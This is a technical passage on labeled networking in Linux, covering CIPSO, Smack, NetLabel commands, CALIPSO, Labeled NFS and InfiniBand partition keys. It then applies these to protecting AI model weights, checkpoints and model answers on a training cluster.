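Replies also need the right label. When a server accepts a TCP connection, the kernel creates a new socket for it, and until 2009 that socket copied its packet label from the client. According to a Linux kernel commit message, this worked only through "happy coincidences": CIPSO carried only levels and categories, and SELinux already required those to be equal for writing. Moore changed the kernel to use the server's own label. In August 2024, another kernel change made SELinux mark accepted IPv6 sockets as labeled too.

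### Smack's text labels

Smack is a simpler security module used by the Tizen operating system. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Smack*, its labels are plain strings of up to 255 characters, and the kernel only tests whether two are equal. Smack has no built-in dominance, so the administrator must write a rule for each permitted access between different labels, such as one that lets TopSecret read Secret.

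Smack treats sending a packet as writing to the receiver, so the sender's label must have write access to the receiving process. The receiver does not need read access to the sender. Because a TCP connection carries packets both ways, two programs with different labels need a rule allowing write access in each direction.

A CIPSO packet has no field for a string, so Smack converts its string labels to a level and categories in one of two ways. For labels that other vendors' systems have to understand, the administrator writes a line such as "SecretFinance 5 3", which maps the label SecretFinance to level 5 and category 3. For other labels, Smack sets the level to 250 and encodes the string in the category bits. The documentation recommends labels of at most 23 characters. At eight bits per character, these need at most 184 bits, which fit in the 240 category bits of tag type 1.

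Another vendor's host would read such a packet as extremely sensitive data in dozens of unknown categories and probably reject it. The automatic encoding is therefore useful only between Smack hosts. Smack uses DOI 3 by default and discards packets with any other DOI until the administrator changes the setting.

### A working configuration

Suppose the small company adds a Linux host with SELinux to its network. Labeled hosts have addresses in 192.168.1.0/24 and use DOI 5. Machines that can't write labels are in 192.168.2.0/24, and all their data is at level 2.

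The administrator first defines the DOI. If the new host's SELinux policy already uses the company's numbers, pass-through is enough:

```
netlabelctl cipso add pass doi:5 tags:1,2,5
```

The kernel tries the bitmap tag first, then the list tag, then the range tag, and uses the first that can hold the label.

If the policy uses other numbers, the DOI needs a translation. On a host where SECRET is s3, FINANCE is c0 and R&D is c1, the command would be this one instead:

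```
netlabelctl cipso add trans doi:5 tags:1 levels:0=1,1=2,2=3,3=5 categories:0=3,1=17
```

The local number comes before each equals sign, and the number in the packet comes after it. A translated DOI can use only bitmaps. Moore's *CIPSO*, the kernel's CIPSO source code, allows lists and ranges only with pass-through.

Next, the administrator assigns the DOI to the labeled addresses:

```
netlabelctl map del default
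netlabelctl map add default address:0.0.0.0/0 protocol:unlbl
netlabelctl map add default address:::/0 protocol:unlbl
netlabelctl map add default address:192.168.1.0/24 protocol:cipso,5
```

The first command removes the existing rule, which sends everything unlabeled. The next two restore that behaviour for all IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, and the last makes an exception for the labeled hosts. Entering these at the machine's own console is safer, because new connections may fail until all four have run.

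The unlabeled machines then need a default label. With the pass-through numbers, level 2 is s2:

```
netlabelctl unlbl add interface:eth0 address:192.168.2.0/24 label:system_u:object_r:netlabel_peer_t:s2
```

An administrator can also refuse unlabeled packets by running "netlabelctl unlbl accept off". Running this over an unlabeled remote login could cut off the administrator's own session.

To test the setup, the administrator lists what the kernel has loaded:

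```
netlabelctl -p cipso list doi:5
netlabelctl -p map list
netlabelctl -p unlbl list
```

A program running at s5:c3 should then connect to a labeled host while a packet capture runs. The IP header should contain the 11 bytes from step 3 above. The administrator should also try a label that the other host must refuse, since a successful connection doesn't show that anything is checking the labels. When everything works, the rules can go in /etc/netlabel.rules. ManKier's *netlabel-config* describes a script that loads them from there.

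### What each mistake looks like

When a Linux host finds a fault in a CIPSO option, its Parameter Problem message includes a pointer to the byte that caused it. If CIPSO is the first option, it starts at byte 20 of the IP header, so the pointer identifies the mistake:

| Mistake | Symptom |
| --- | --- |
| The receiver has no definition for the DOI | The receiver drops every labeled packet, with pointer 22 |
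| The receiver's tag list lacks the sender's tag type | Most labels work, but those with high category numbers fail, with pointer 26 |
| The receiver has no translation for the level | Packets at that level fail, with pointer 29 |
| The receiver has no translation for a category | Packets in that category fail, with pointer 30 |
| The sender has no translation, or the label is too large | The program gets an error when it opens a socket or connects, and no packet leaves |
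| The destination address has no mapping | Packets leave without an option, and the receiver applies its default label or refuses them |
| SELinux policy does not permit the traffic | A valid packet arrives, but the program never gets it |
| A router drops IP options | Connections to labeled addresses time out, while those to unlabeled addresses work |
| The DOI uses pass-through, but the two hosts' numbers differ | Everything seems to work, but the labels are wrong |

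If a label doesn't fit within the 40-byte limit on IP options, the kernel returns the error code that Linux programs normally display as "No space left on device", so a user might think the disk is full and start deleting files. A missing translation produces "Operation not permitted".

The SELinux problem usually comes from a missing policy rule. Moore explains that, by default, SELinux gives labeled network traffic the type netlabel_peer_t and unlabeled traffic the type unlabeled_t. The policy has to let each program receive the type it needs. The denial should be in the audit log, and the sender may also get a Destination Unreachable message with the reason "administratively prohibited".

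The last mistake in the table produces no error. If the host where SECRET FINANCE is s3:c0 uses pass-through, it sends the payroll record with the label (3, {0}), and other hosts protect the record according to whatever that label means in the company's table.

Removing a DOI can also cause programs to send unlabeled data, because netlabelctl deletes every mapping that uses the DOI. Programs that had their own mapping then fall back to the default one, which may not label their data.

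### The parts of the context that CIPSO leaves out

CIPSO's standard tags have room for the level and categories but not for SELinux's user, role or type. The payroll program's context therefore changes on the way:

| | User | Role | Type | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending program | system_u | system_r | payroll_t | s5:c3 |
| Label at the receiver | system_u | object_r | netlabel_peer_t | s5:c3 |

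Packt's *Supporting CIPSO with NetLabel and SELinux* describes the result as a common default type for all such traffic. The file server can't enforce a rule that only payroll_t may request the payroll, because it can't distinguish payroll_t from a web browser running at s5:c3. This is a serious loss, since most SELinux policies rely heavily on types. For this reason, *Secure Networking with SELinux* (2007) covered labeled IPsec, which carries the whole context, instead of NetLabel, which it called useful mainly for working with older trusted systems.

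Within one machine, NetLabel can preserve all four parts. The kernel has a number, called a secid, for each context in use, and a private CIPSO tag, type 128, holds this number in four bytes. If the administrator gives this local scheme DOI 6, a packet between two programs on the same host has an option that starts 86 0C 00 00 00 06 80 06 and ends with the secid.

Each machine has its own list of secids, so on another machine the number would be meaningless or, worse, match a different context. The kernel therefore accepts this tag only on the loopback interface, which connects a machine to itself. Moore planned the feature in 2008 because labeled IPsec was slow and troublesome for loopback traffic.

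### 1,024 categories and 240 bits

SELinux policies usually define 1,024 categories, c0 to c1023, but a CIPSO bitmap can represent only c0 to c239. This limit matters for containers because tools such as Podman give each one a random pair of categories to keep it apart from the others, and only about 5% of the possible pairs fit in the bitmap.

With pass-through, a list tag can hold any such pair and a range tag can hold the full set, if the receiver supports these optional tags. With translation, the administrator can map any 240 of the local categories to low numbers for use in packets, but a program with one of the remaining categories can't open a labeled connection.

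Linux also interprets the limit on ranges slightly differently from the IETF draft, which allows seven. Moore noticed that an eighth fits if the lowest range goes down to category 0, because seven full ranges take 28 bytes and the lowest needs only two more. A receiver that follows the draft strictly could reject a label with eight ranges.

NetLabel supports only some of the FIPS 188 additions. The Linux kernel source has names for tag types 6 (release groups) and 7 (free-form data), but the kernel rejects any DOI definition that lists them. When NetLabel adds a label directly to a finished packet, it overwrites any other IP options to make sure the label fits, so a packet that needs both CIPSO and RIPSO labels would lose the RIPSO label.

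### CALIPSO, the label for IPv6

StJohns and colleagues specified CALIPSO in July 2009. CIPSO's choice of tags had made labels hard for routers to read at full speed, so CALIPSO has only one layout:

| Field | Bytes | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type | 1 | 7 |
| Length | 1 | Number of bytes after this field, at least 8 |
| DOI | 4 | Domain of interpretation |
| Bitmap length | 1 | Number of four-byte words in the bitmap |
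| Level | 1 | 0 to 255, from least to most sensitive |
| Checksum | 2 | A 16-bit code for detecting accidental damage |
| Bitmap | 0 or more | One bit for each category |

The payroll record's label would be 07 0C 00 00 00 05 01 05 xx xx 10 00 00 00, where xx xx is the checksum. The sender computes the checksum over the whole option, with the checksum field set to zero.

IPv6 puts options in separate headers after the main one, so the 40-byte limit no longer applies. The length byte still limits the bitmap to 244 bytes, or 1,952 categories, which is enough for any SELinux label. However, a label with only category 1,000 needs a 128-byte bitmap, while a CIPSO list would need two bytes.

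A router needs just four values to check a DOI's labels on an interface: the minimum and maximum level and the minimum and maximum bitmap. StJohns and colleagues wanted the check to be simple enough to build into a chip. Every system must support two DOIs at once.

CALIPSO goes in the hop-by-hop header, which is meant for every router on the path. IPv6 also has a header for options that only the destination reads, but routers that enforce labels could not use a label there. The option's type number is coded so that any machine that doesn't recognise CALIPSO should skip it. Some IPv6 hosts had bugs and still could not handle the option, which is one reason the last gateway before an unlabeled host removes it.

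The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) attached a warning to the specification, calling the general deployment of hop-by-hop options problematic and discouraging new protocols that use them. The IESG accepted CALIPSO as an exception for closed networks but declared it unsuitable for the public Internet. The specification is Informational, so CALIPSO isn't an Internet standard, although IANA keeps a registry of its DOIs. DOIs up to 16,777,215 are available for private use, so the company can keep DOI 5 without applying to IANA.

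Linux has supported CALIPSO since version 4.8. These commands label traffic to a range of IPv6 addresses:

```
netlabelctl calipso add pass doi:5
netlabelctl map add default address:2001:db8:1::/64 protocol:calipso,5
```

The kernel code in Moore and Davies's *CALIPSO* supports only pass-through, so a host that relies on translation for IPv4 can't use the same DOI correctly over IPv6 unless the company renumbers the levels and categories in its SELinux policy. There is no local tag either. The specification deliberately leaves out types like SELinux's, and StJohns and colleagues suggested a separate option for anyone who needs them.

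### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Developers still maintain this code, but most of their recent work fixes bugs in old features. Several of the bugs had existed so long that few people can have been using those features.

Until 2025, Smack could not correctly read a CIPSO label that had a level but no categories, such as plain SECRET. A first fix in 2023 was wrong. Schaufler (2025) accepted a better one in February, in *smack*, and *Smack patches for 6.15* includes it. That September, Andreev (2025) fixed another Smack bug. Before that fix, if an administrator changed the DOI and later changed it back, only programs running at the default label for unlabeled packets could still use the network.

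Smack still lacked CALIPSO in early 2025. In *smack*, Andreev (2025) quotes Smack's author, Casey Schaufler, who wrote that CALIPSO ought to replace Smack's existing IPv6 code and invited Andreev to try it. SELinux users had CALIPSO, but the crash that NVD recorded in 2025 had been possible since Linux 4.8, the first version to include CALIPSO.

In NetLabel, the kernel validates a CIPSO option when the packet arrives but reads it again later to get the label. Tang (May 2026) reported that an ordinary user could set up a firewall rule that rewrites the option between these two steps, and proposed a patch that checks the option again before the second reading.

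CIPSO will probably remain in Linux for some time, if only because it is hard to remove. In July 2026, Fernandez Mancera (2026), in *net*, proposed a way to build Linux without IPv4. CIPSO would be useless in such a kernel, but it was too closely tied to the rest of NetLabel to leave out, so the patch only bypasses the parts that handle IPv4 packets.

### Connecting Linux to Solaris

Trusted Extensions succeeded Trusted Solaris and comes with Solaris 11, whose latest major release, 11.4, came out in 2018. One of NetLabel's original purposes was to work with Sun's systems. Moore's 2008 presentation lists Trusted Solaris and Hewlett-Packard's HP-UX CMW among the systems that could exchange CIPSO labels with Linux. According to the kernel's Smack documentation, any other CIPSO system on the network will "usually" be Trusted Solaris.

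Neither source describes a test or gives version numbers, and both refer to the older Solaris product. A current Linux host and a Trusted Extensions host can probably exchange labels because they share a packet format, but an organisation should test its own versions before relying on this.

The safest configuration is to give both hosts the same DOI and have Linux send only tag type 1. If the two label tables use different numbers, the administrator can translate them on the Linux side. The two programs should run at the same label, since Trusted Extensions normally expects that. On a Smack host, the administrator also has to set the DOI and write an explicit mapping for every label that the Solaris host will receive.

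Even then, the Solaris host receives only a level and categories, not the sender's SELinux type. Linux also can't send it user IDs or privileges through NetLabel, which two Trusted Solaris hosts could exchange with TSIX. A server that needs the user's identity has to get it from the application, for example through a login.

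## Carrying labels with model weights between cluster nodes

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program can run the model, so a company may treat them as its most sensitive data. Weights often move between computers in packets that the kernel never handles, so the kernel can't write or check labels on those packets.

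Suppose the small company trains a model with a trillion weights on its own financial and research documents. At two bytes each, the weights take up 2 terabytes (TB). The company adds category 40, WEIGHTS, to its table and labels the file SECRET FINANCE R&D WEIGHTS, or (5, {3, 17, 40}). On an SELinux host that is s5:c3,c17,c40. The fixed-length CIPSO option for it takes 20 bytes:

86 14 00 00 00 05 01 0E 00 05 10 00 40 00 00 80 00 00 00 00

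The company runs the model on a cluster of 16 servers, called nodes. Each node has eight accelerators, which are graphics processors or similar chips with their own memory. Each of the 128 accelerators holds one shard of the weights, about 15.6 gigabytes (GB).

| Where the weights are | What could carry the label | How the label gets lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage | A file attribute or an object's tag | The server or the node does not support labels |
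| Node memory | The label of the process | A trusted process mixes data under several labels |
| Accelerator memory | The label of the process using the accelerator | Another process gets the memory before anything clears it |
| Network between nodes | A partition, an encryption key or the connection's setup | The network card sends the data without the kernel |
| Checkpoint | The label of the new file | The program saves to storage without labels |

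During training, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that it can resume after a fault. The specifications for labeled files and packets do not mention weights, so applying them to this cluster takes some extrapolation.

### From storage to a node

The basic version of NFS has no field for a file's label. Haynes (2016) added one in RFC 7862, the specification of NFS version 4.2. The field contains the label itself, which NFS transports without interpreting, and a label format specifier, which gives the label's format and meaning, much as a DOI does in a packet.

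When a node saves a new weights file, the label gets to the server like this:

1. The node works out a label from its own policy.
2. It sends the label in the same request that creates the file.
3. The server checks whether this node may use that label. Haynes (2014), in *Requirements for Labeled NFS*, requires it to reject any label outside the set it permits from that machine.
4. The server attaches the label before any other program can see the file.

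Without the last rule, another program could open a new checkpoint before it was labeled. Haynes also requires authentication, integrity and privacy for every label sent over the network. CIPSO leaves these protections to other protocols.

How much protection this gives depends on which machines enforce the labels. Haynes defines three modes:

| Mode | What the server does | What the node does |
| --- | --- | --- |
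| Full | Stores and enforces labels | Enforces labels |
| Limited server | Stores labels without enforcing them | Enforces labels |
| Guest | Only one of the two machines handles labels | Only one of the two machines handles labels |

In full mode, the server also needs the label of the process requesting the file. Ordinary NFS requests do not include it, and adding it requires RPCSEC_GSSv3, a newer version of the underlying security protocol. Without that version, the server can still decide access from the user's credentials, but it cannot compare the process's label with the file's.

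Some storage products support only limited server mode. According to VAST Data's *NFSv4.2 Security Labels*, its storage clusters store and return labels but leave all enforcement to the nodes. If one node has SELinux turned off, a user there with ordinary permission to open the file can read the weights regardless of their label. Haynes warns that such a user can also change the label. VAST's system reports a default context ending in s0, the lowest level, for any file without a label, so if someone uploads the weights by a route that does not set one, every node will treat them as the least sensitive data.

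On a Linux file server, the administrator has to turn labels on. Red Hat made "off" the default after labels had caused unexpected permission problems on clients when their servers were upgraded to version 7.3. The company's server would need this line in its list of exported directories:

```
/weights 192.168.1.0/24(rw,security_label)
```

Each node then mounts the directory with version 4.2, and an administrator labels the file:

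```
mount -t nfs -o v4.2 server:/weights /mnt/weights
chcon -l s5:c3,c17,c40 /mnt/weights/shard-001
```

Running "ls -Z" on the server and on the node should now show the same label, as in Red Hat's *Configuration Examples*. This confirms only that the label arrived, so the administrator should also try to open the file from a process at a lower label. According to the manual text in CentOS, the option works only if all the clients use a consistent security policy. A node where c40 means something else would apply the wrong rules to the weights.

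Large clusters may use parallel NFS, in which a metadata server gives each node the locations of a file's pieces and the node fetches them directly from many storage devices. The label stays on the metadata server, so the devices that send the weights do not have it. Haynes recommends that a storage device use NFS's existing provisions to check each access with the metadata server.

Labels can also change while a file is in use. A node can ask for a delegation, a temporary right to work on its own copy, and the server must recall the delegation before it changes the label. The recall reaches the node's file system but does not affect weights that a program has already loaded into 128 accelerators. To apply the new label to those weights, the company would have to restart the job.

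Many companies keep weights in an object store instead, a service from which programs fetch whole files over the web. Amazon's S3, for example, lets users attach up to ten tags to an object, and access rules can refer to them. The company could add a tag with the value s5:c3,c17,c40. The node's kernel would not act on the tag, because it handles only an encrypted web connection. A trusted download program would have to read the tag, check that the node may hold data under that label, and create the local file with it. It would be simpler to keep a separate bucket (a top-level container) for each label. The download program could then take the label from the bucket's name, so a missing tag would do no harm.

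### In node and accelerator memory

SELinux compares a process's label with a file's label when the process opens the file. After that, the weights are ordinary bytes in the process's memory, and only the process's label applies to them. This works as long as the process has one label. If it runs at s5:c3,c17,c40 and also reads a press release, anything it writes will get the same label as the weights, which is inconvenient but safe. A privileged process that works at several labels has to keep the data for each label separate itself, as the TSIX meeting server does with its three messages.

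The process then uses a driver to copy each shard into an accelerator. SELinux can control which processes open the accelerator's device file, but it does not label the accelerator's memory. If neither the driver nor the hardware clears that memory before a program at a lower label gets the accelerator, the program may be able to read 15.6 GB of weights. The 1985 criteria required systems to prevent this with ordinary storage. For accelerators, the simplest equivalent is to give each one a single label at a time and clear its memory before changing the label.

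### Network cards that bypass the kernel

In ordinary networking, the kernel copies a program's data into packets, and NetLabel can add a label at that point. Copying 2 TB this way keeps the processors busy and slows the transfer. Clusters therefore use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the sending machine's network card reads data directly from memory and the receiving machine's card writes it directly into memory. On many clusters, the cards can also read and write the accelerators' memory.

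The kernel takes part only in the setup. A program calls the kernel to create a queue pair (one queue for sending and one for receiving) and to register the memory regions that the card may use. After that, the program submits its instructions directly to the card.

InfiniBand is a separate kind of network built for remote direct memory access (RDMA). RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) runs InfiniBand's transport protocol over Ethernet, and its second version puts each message in an ordinary IP packet addressed to UDP port 4791. NVIDIA's *MLNX_OFED Software* explains that RoCE traffic bypasses the Ethernet driver and so does not appear in the Ethernet device's counters. NetLabel works in the kernel's network code, so it cannot label or reject these packets.

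TSIX has the same problem. It put attributes in front of the data and relied on the receiving system to remove them, but with RDMA the network card writes whatever arrives into the program's memory. Labeled NFS avoids this because it sends the label in NFS requests, which the kernels at both ends handle even when NFS runs over RDMA. Nodes could therefore pass each other shards as labeled files. This would be fast enough for loading a model, but far too slow for the results that nodes exchange many times a second during training.

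A RoCE packet has an IP header, so a card could in principle add a CIPSO option to it, but the available evidence suggests that cards do not. Roberto, in *Trouble on ConnectX5 & RoCE v2 on Linux programming*, quotes the RoCE specification on how a card delivers datagrams, which are single messages sent without a connection. The first 40 bytes of the receiving buffer are for the IP header, which takes up 20 of them for IPv4 and all 40 for IPv6. Those are the sizes of the headers without options, so the layout has no space for CIPSO or CALIPSO.

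Operating system code is consistent with this. FreeBSD sets the IPv4 header length to five words, or 20 bytes, when it computes the checksum for such a packet. In the Linux kernel's *linux/include/rdma/ib_pack.h*, the structure for an IPv4 header in RDMA packets ends with the destination address and has no options field. All three sources cover datagram headers. For most RDMA traffic, the card builds the headers itself. A manufacturer could add label support there, but would also have to give the kernel a way to set the label and the permitted range.

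An NVIDIA engineer told Roberto that a packet capture on the usual Ethernet device misses RoCE traffic, and that the capture has to run on the RDMA device. On a cluster where NetLabel is set up correctly, an administrator testing on the Ethernet device could therefore see labels on every captured packet while the weights leave through the same card unlabeled.

### Partition keys under SELinux

The partition key in an InfiniBand packet can serve partly as a label. An administrator can divide an InfiniBand network into partitions, and every packet contains a 16-bit key that identifies its partition. One bit of the key records the type of membership, so there can be at most 32,767 partitions. With four levels and 12 categories, that is enough to give each pairing of a level with a set of categories its own partition, since 4 × 2¹² = 16,384.

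Jurgens (2017), in *[PATCH v7 0/9] SELinux support for Infiniband RDMA*, describes how SELinux can control who uses each partition. Jurgens worked for Mellanox, which made the cards. Because the kernel does not handle the packets, it has to make its decision during setup:

1. The network's central controller, the Subnet Manager, assigns each port the partitions it may use.
2. The administrator gives each partition key a context in the SELinux policy, and writes rules for which processes may use it.
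3. A program creates a queue pair, which inherits the security context of the process.
4. The program chooses a port and a partition for the queue pair. The kernel asks SELinux whether that context may use that partition, and refuses if not.
5. The program starts sending. The card puts the partition key in every packet, and the hardware keeps the partitions apart.

If the policy or the list of partitions changes, the kernel rechecks the existing queue pairs and stops any that no longer have permission. SELinux also controls which programs may send management commands, because a program that could reassign ports could bypass all the other checks.

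Jurgens (2016) says in *InfiniBand SELinux Support* that users keep normal network speed because the checks are only in the control path. The slides describe a test with two roles, staff and admin, and four partitions. When an admin program tried to connect to a staff program on the staff partition, the admin side got a "permission denied" error, but the staff side saw only a failed connection. Whoever investigates therefore has to look at the right machine to find the cause, as on a network that silently drops labeled packets.

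The company could assign partition 5 to the weights and let only the model's processes use it. Partitions match labels well in one respect, since each partition needs only one label. RDMA traffic usually runs in both directions, which already requires the two programs to have the same label.

Partition keys have several weaknesses as labels, though. Jurgens's sample policy puts every partition at level s0 and separates them by SELinux type, so the administrator has to make sure by hand that the types match the labels. In the test, both roles could use the default partition, and if the company leaves that open, programs at different labels can communicate over it. A partition key is also only a number and, as Jurgens points out, not a cryptographic key, so it does not stop an intruder on the cable from reading or altering a packet.

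A bigger gap for AI clusters, many of which use RoCE, is that Linux makes these checks only on InfiniBand. RoCE packets also have a partition key, which a reply to Derek in *RoCEv2 specification* lists among the fields of the 12-byte transport header. But in the Linux kernel's *linux/drivers/infiniband/core/security.c*, the code that checks the key for a port returns success immediately if the port does not use the InfiniBand protocol. The code does not mention RoCE, but presumably exempts it too.

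The exemption dates from December 2017. The original checks had broken iWARP, another form of RDMA that runs over ordinary IP networks, because iWARP devices returned an error when the kernel queried their partition key. The fix, in Kroah-Hartman (2017), in *[PATCH 4.14 096/164] IB/core*, skipped enforcement on links other than InfiniBand "for now", and a copy of the code from May 2026 still skipped it. An administrator who wrote a partition policy on InfiniBand and then moved the cluster to RoCE would probably lose the policy's protection without seeing an error.

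Monitoring could reveal some of this, but IPFIX, the standard format for reporting network flows, has had no field for the partition key. An IETF draft proposes one, along with fields for other parts of the RoCE header.

### The cost of labeling every packet

If a card could add a CIPSO option to each packet, the extra bytes would cost very little. RoCE has several packet sizes, of which Dimitropoulos (2020), in *RoCE v2 packet size*, mentions 4,096 and 2,048 bytes. Taking these as the amount of data in each packet, and leaving out the other headers, moving the 2 TB of weights once over a 400-gigabit link works out as follows:

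| | 4,096 bytes per packet | 2,048 bytes per packet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packets | 488 million | 977 million |
| Time without labels | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Packets per second | 12.2 million | 24.4 million |
| Time available for each check | 82 nanoseconds | 41 nanoseconds |
| Extra data from a 20-byte option | 0.5% | 1% |
| Extra time for the option | 0.2 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

Checking the labels is the hard part. A 3 GHz processor has about 250 cycles for each of the larger packets. That might be enough to compare a level and a short bitmap, but fetching the packet from memory could take most of those cycles, and the processor would get no other work done. It would also have to handle every packet, which RDMA is meant to avoid. If each of the 128 accelerators has its own 400-gigabit card, the cluster has to check about 1.6 billion packets a second.

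A chip in the card could do this. StJohns and colleagues designed CALIPSO's fixed layout for such chips when 10-gigabit Ethernet was widely available and faster standards were still in development. The label for the weights needs a bitmap of two four-byte words. With its header and padding, it would add 24 bytes to each packet, compared with 20 for CIPSO. But a manufacturer would have to build the feature for a market that may be very small, judging by the history of label-aware routers.

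Checking labels at setup takes far less work. If every accelerator has a connection to every other, the cluster needs 128 × 127 = 16,256 queue pairs. Checking each queue pair once requires about 1/30,000 as many checks as moving the weights once in labeled packets, and the queue pairs can last for the whole job.

### Connections, partitions and encryption keys

A label at setup has to stand for everything the queue pair sends afterwards. That suits a model's processes, because they run under one label throughout. There are three places to put such a label:

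| Label attached to | Extra bytes per packet | What separates the data after setup | Support on current systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The connection | 0 | Only the two kernels' decision at setup | Would need changes to the kernel |
| The partition | 0, since the field exists already | The cards and switches | SELinux on InfiniBand, apparently not on RoCE |
| The encryption key | Up to 32 with MACsec | Cryptography in the cards | Some cards can encrypt RoCE, but the link to a label is missing |

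Labeling a connection between queue pairs looks easy, because programs often exchange the queue pair details over an ordinary TCP connection, which NetLabel can label. Two programs with different labels would then fail to connect.

A Trojan horse could get around this. Suppose it runs inside the model's process at SECRET, with an accomplice at UNCLASSIFIED on another node. The accomplice writes its queue pair number and access code to an UNCLASSIFIED file, which the reading rule lets the Trojan horse read. The Trojan horse then sends datagrams full of weights straight to the accomplice, bypassing NetLabel. To prevent this, the kernel would have to check the label when the program sets up the queue pair, and the card would have to confine the queue pair to destinations with that label. InfiniBand partitions already do both.

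Encryption also works on Ethernet, where MACsec encrypts frames between machines on the same local network. NVIDIA's *Networking Linux Kernel Upstream Release Notes* list hardware support for this, including for RoCE, on its ConnectX-7 and later cards. If the company used a different MACsec key for each label, a node without the key for the weights could not read them even if a switch sent them to it by mistake. The key would stand for the label, as it does in labeled IPsec. The kernel would still have to restrict each process to the encrypted interface for its own label, which SELinux's existing RDMA checks do not do.

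If this company can use InfiniBand, partitions are the most practical choice. On RoCE, separate keys or physically separate networks would be safer than a partition key that the kernel does not check.

### What each node would need

Together, the rules for labeled files and packets imply requirements for the cluster. The requirements for accelerators and memory regions are extrapolations.

- All the nodes, storage servers and gateways need one agreed DOI. The company also has to keep three other tables consistent with it: the label format for NFS, the contexts in the SELinux policy, and the partition or key for each label. A mistake in any of them could produce a wrong label without an error, as when two CIPSO hosts number their levels differently.
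- Every node needs a trusted labeler, either the kernel or a small program that someone has reviewed. The software that trains and runs the model should not set labels. It often includes large amounts of outside code, any of which could contain a Trojan horse.
- Every node needs a label range. A node for testing new software might be limited to (3, {17}), so the storage server would refuse to give it the weights and the network would not assign it their partition. The server and the network have to enforce the range too, since an intruder who controls a node could change its own settings.
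- Every memory region that a card can reach needs a label. When a program registers a region, it gets a key that lets other machines read or write it, and anyone with the key and a suitable connection can use it. The kernel should record the label of the process at registration and refuse to connect the region to a queue pair with a different one.

Protection domains, which cards already support, could help with the last requirement. Each region and each queue pair belongs to a protection domain, and the card rejects an access if the two domains differ. If the kernel gave every protection domain exactly one label, the card would enforce the separation on each access without reading any labels. The kernel would have to prevent processes at different labels from sharing a domain.

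### Shards, copies and checkpoints

Programs constantly make new data out of weights, and each new piece needs a label. Under the rules against reading up and writing down, anything a process writes must have a label that dominates every file it has read. The lowest such label has the highest level among the inputs and all of their categories:

L(result) = max(L(A), L(B)) and C(result) = C(A) ∪ C(B).

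The company trained its model on documents labeled (3, {3}) and (3, {17}), so the weights must be at least (3, {3, 17}). It raised them to (5, {3, 17, 40}) because the model as a whole is worth more than any of the documents. Here is how the rule applies to what the cluster makes from the weights:

| Derived data | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of 128 shards | (5, {3, 17, 40}) | It is part of the weights |
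| Copy at four bits per weight | (5, {3, 17, 40}) | It takes 0.5 TB and may work almost as well as the original |
| Checkpoint | (5, {3, 17, 40}) | Someone could run it or continue training it |
| Further training on (5, {20}) data | (5, {3, 17, 20, 40}) | The new data adds a category |
| Gradients | (5, {3, 17, 40}) | They depend on the weights and the documents |

Giving shards a lower label than the whole model would be a mistake, even though one shard is of little use alone. A person with access to all 128 shards at the lower label would have the whole model, and checks on individual shards would not detect this.

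The same difficulty applies to a copy that has been quantised to store each weight in four bits. The file is a quarter of the size and contains none of the original numbers, so software that looks for copies by comparing bytes would not recognise it. The label still carries over if the quantising program runs under mandatory access control, because the kernel gives the output the label of the process without needing to examine the contents.

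Categories accumulate under this rule. After the further training in the table, people need permission for category 20 to use the new weights, even if very little of the data was in that category. The company might do better to train separate models for different groups of staff, or to leave out the most restricted documents.

### Answers to users

The rule is too restrictive when applied to the model's answers. An answer is also derived from the weights, so it gets the label (5, {3, 17, 40}), and only people cleared for the weights may read it. An ordinary employee could ask the model a question but not read the answer.

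An answer of 2,000 bytes is a billionth the size of the weights and normally reveals little about them. But the system can't lower the answer's label by itself. StJohns and colleagues forbid a CALIPSO system to lower labels automatically in its default configuration. They allow a security officer to turn on such a feature if the product has one, but they don't recommend it. The usual alternative is review by a person, and nobody can review every answer from a busy model.

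The company therefore needs an authorised exception. A small trusted program could provide it, with a privilege for exactly one change, from (5, {3, 17, 40}) to (3, {3, 17}). This removes the part of the label that protects the weights and keeps the part that comes from the training documents, since a model's output can repeat its training data. A separate category for weights makes the exception easy to define. The program then has to add the labels of the question and any documents that came with it. If an employee asks about a file labeled (3, {20}), the answer should be labeled (3, {3, 17, 20}).

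Even with the exception, an engineer who has permission for R&D but not for FINANCE can't read any of this model's answers, because some of its training documents are labeled FINANCE. The company can change this only by training a model without those documents or by accepting the risk that payroll data will appear in a reply.

The exception also makes it possible to leak the weights. A Trojan horse in the model's software could hide pieces of them in thousands of answers. The release program could not reliably detect this, but it can limit the total amount released. At 10 GB a day, enough for five million answers of 2,000 bytes, sending out all the weights would take 200 days, and sending the four-bit copy would take 50. The limit gives the company time to notice a leak, but it would not protect a secret short enough to fit in one sentence.

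### One label for the whole cluster

The company could avoid most of this by treating the whole cluster as system high. Every node, disk and cable inside it would have the label (5, {3, 17, 40}), and a gateway at the edge would check what goes in and out. StJohns and colleagues describe this kind of layout as one of the two most common on labeled networks.

Nothing inside the cluster has to change. The cards can use RDMA at full speed over RoCE or InfiniBand, and the accelerators, memory regions and training software need no labels. The gateway has much less work to do than the cards. Five million answers a day is about 58 a second, while a single card inside the cluster handles 12.2 million packets a second. New weights and checkpoints are much larger than answers, but a gateway that transfers them as files needs to check only one label per file.

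The drawback is that everything in the cluster counts as SECRET FINANCE R&D WEIGHTS, including error logs, training charts and fan temperature readings, so all of it has to go through the release program before an uncleared person may see it. If releases are frequent, administrators will be tempted to loosen the release rules. Everyone with an account on the cluster also needs permission for all three categories, even an engineer who only repairs network cables.

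Under this arrangement, no label check will stop an intruder who takes over one node from requesting shards from the other 15. Labeling every connection would not help much either, because all the nodes that run the model have the same label. Ordinary permissions, separate accounts and encryption are needed to keep one node from reading another's shard.

Internal labels become useful when groups with different permissions share the cluster. If a second team trains a model on data in category 20, and neither team may read the other's weights, a single cluster-wide label would give both teams access to both models. The company could label every connection, or it could divide the nodes into two pools, each with its own label, network and gateway. StJohns and colleagues allow several virtual networks on one physical port, each with its own label range, so the pools might not need separate cables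 for ordinary traffic.

Two pools would be easier to build with current equipment, but they waste capacity when one team is busy and the other is not. To lend a node to the other team, an administrator would have to stop its jobs, clear its memory, accelerators and local disks, and move it to the other network. This would be a minor delay for training runs that last weeks. A company that switches nodes between teams every few minutes would have more reason to use labels inside the cluster.
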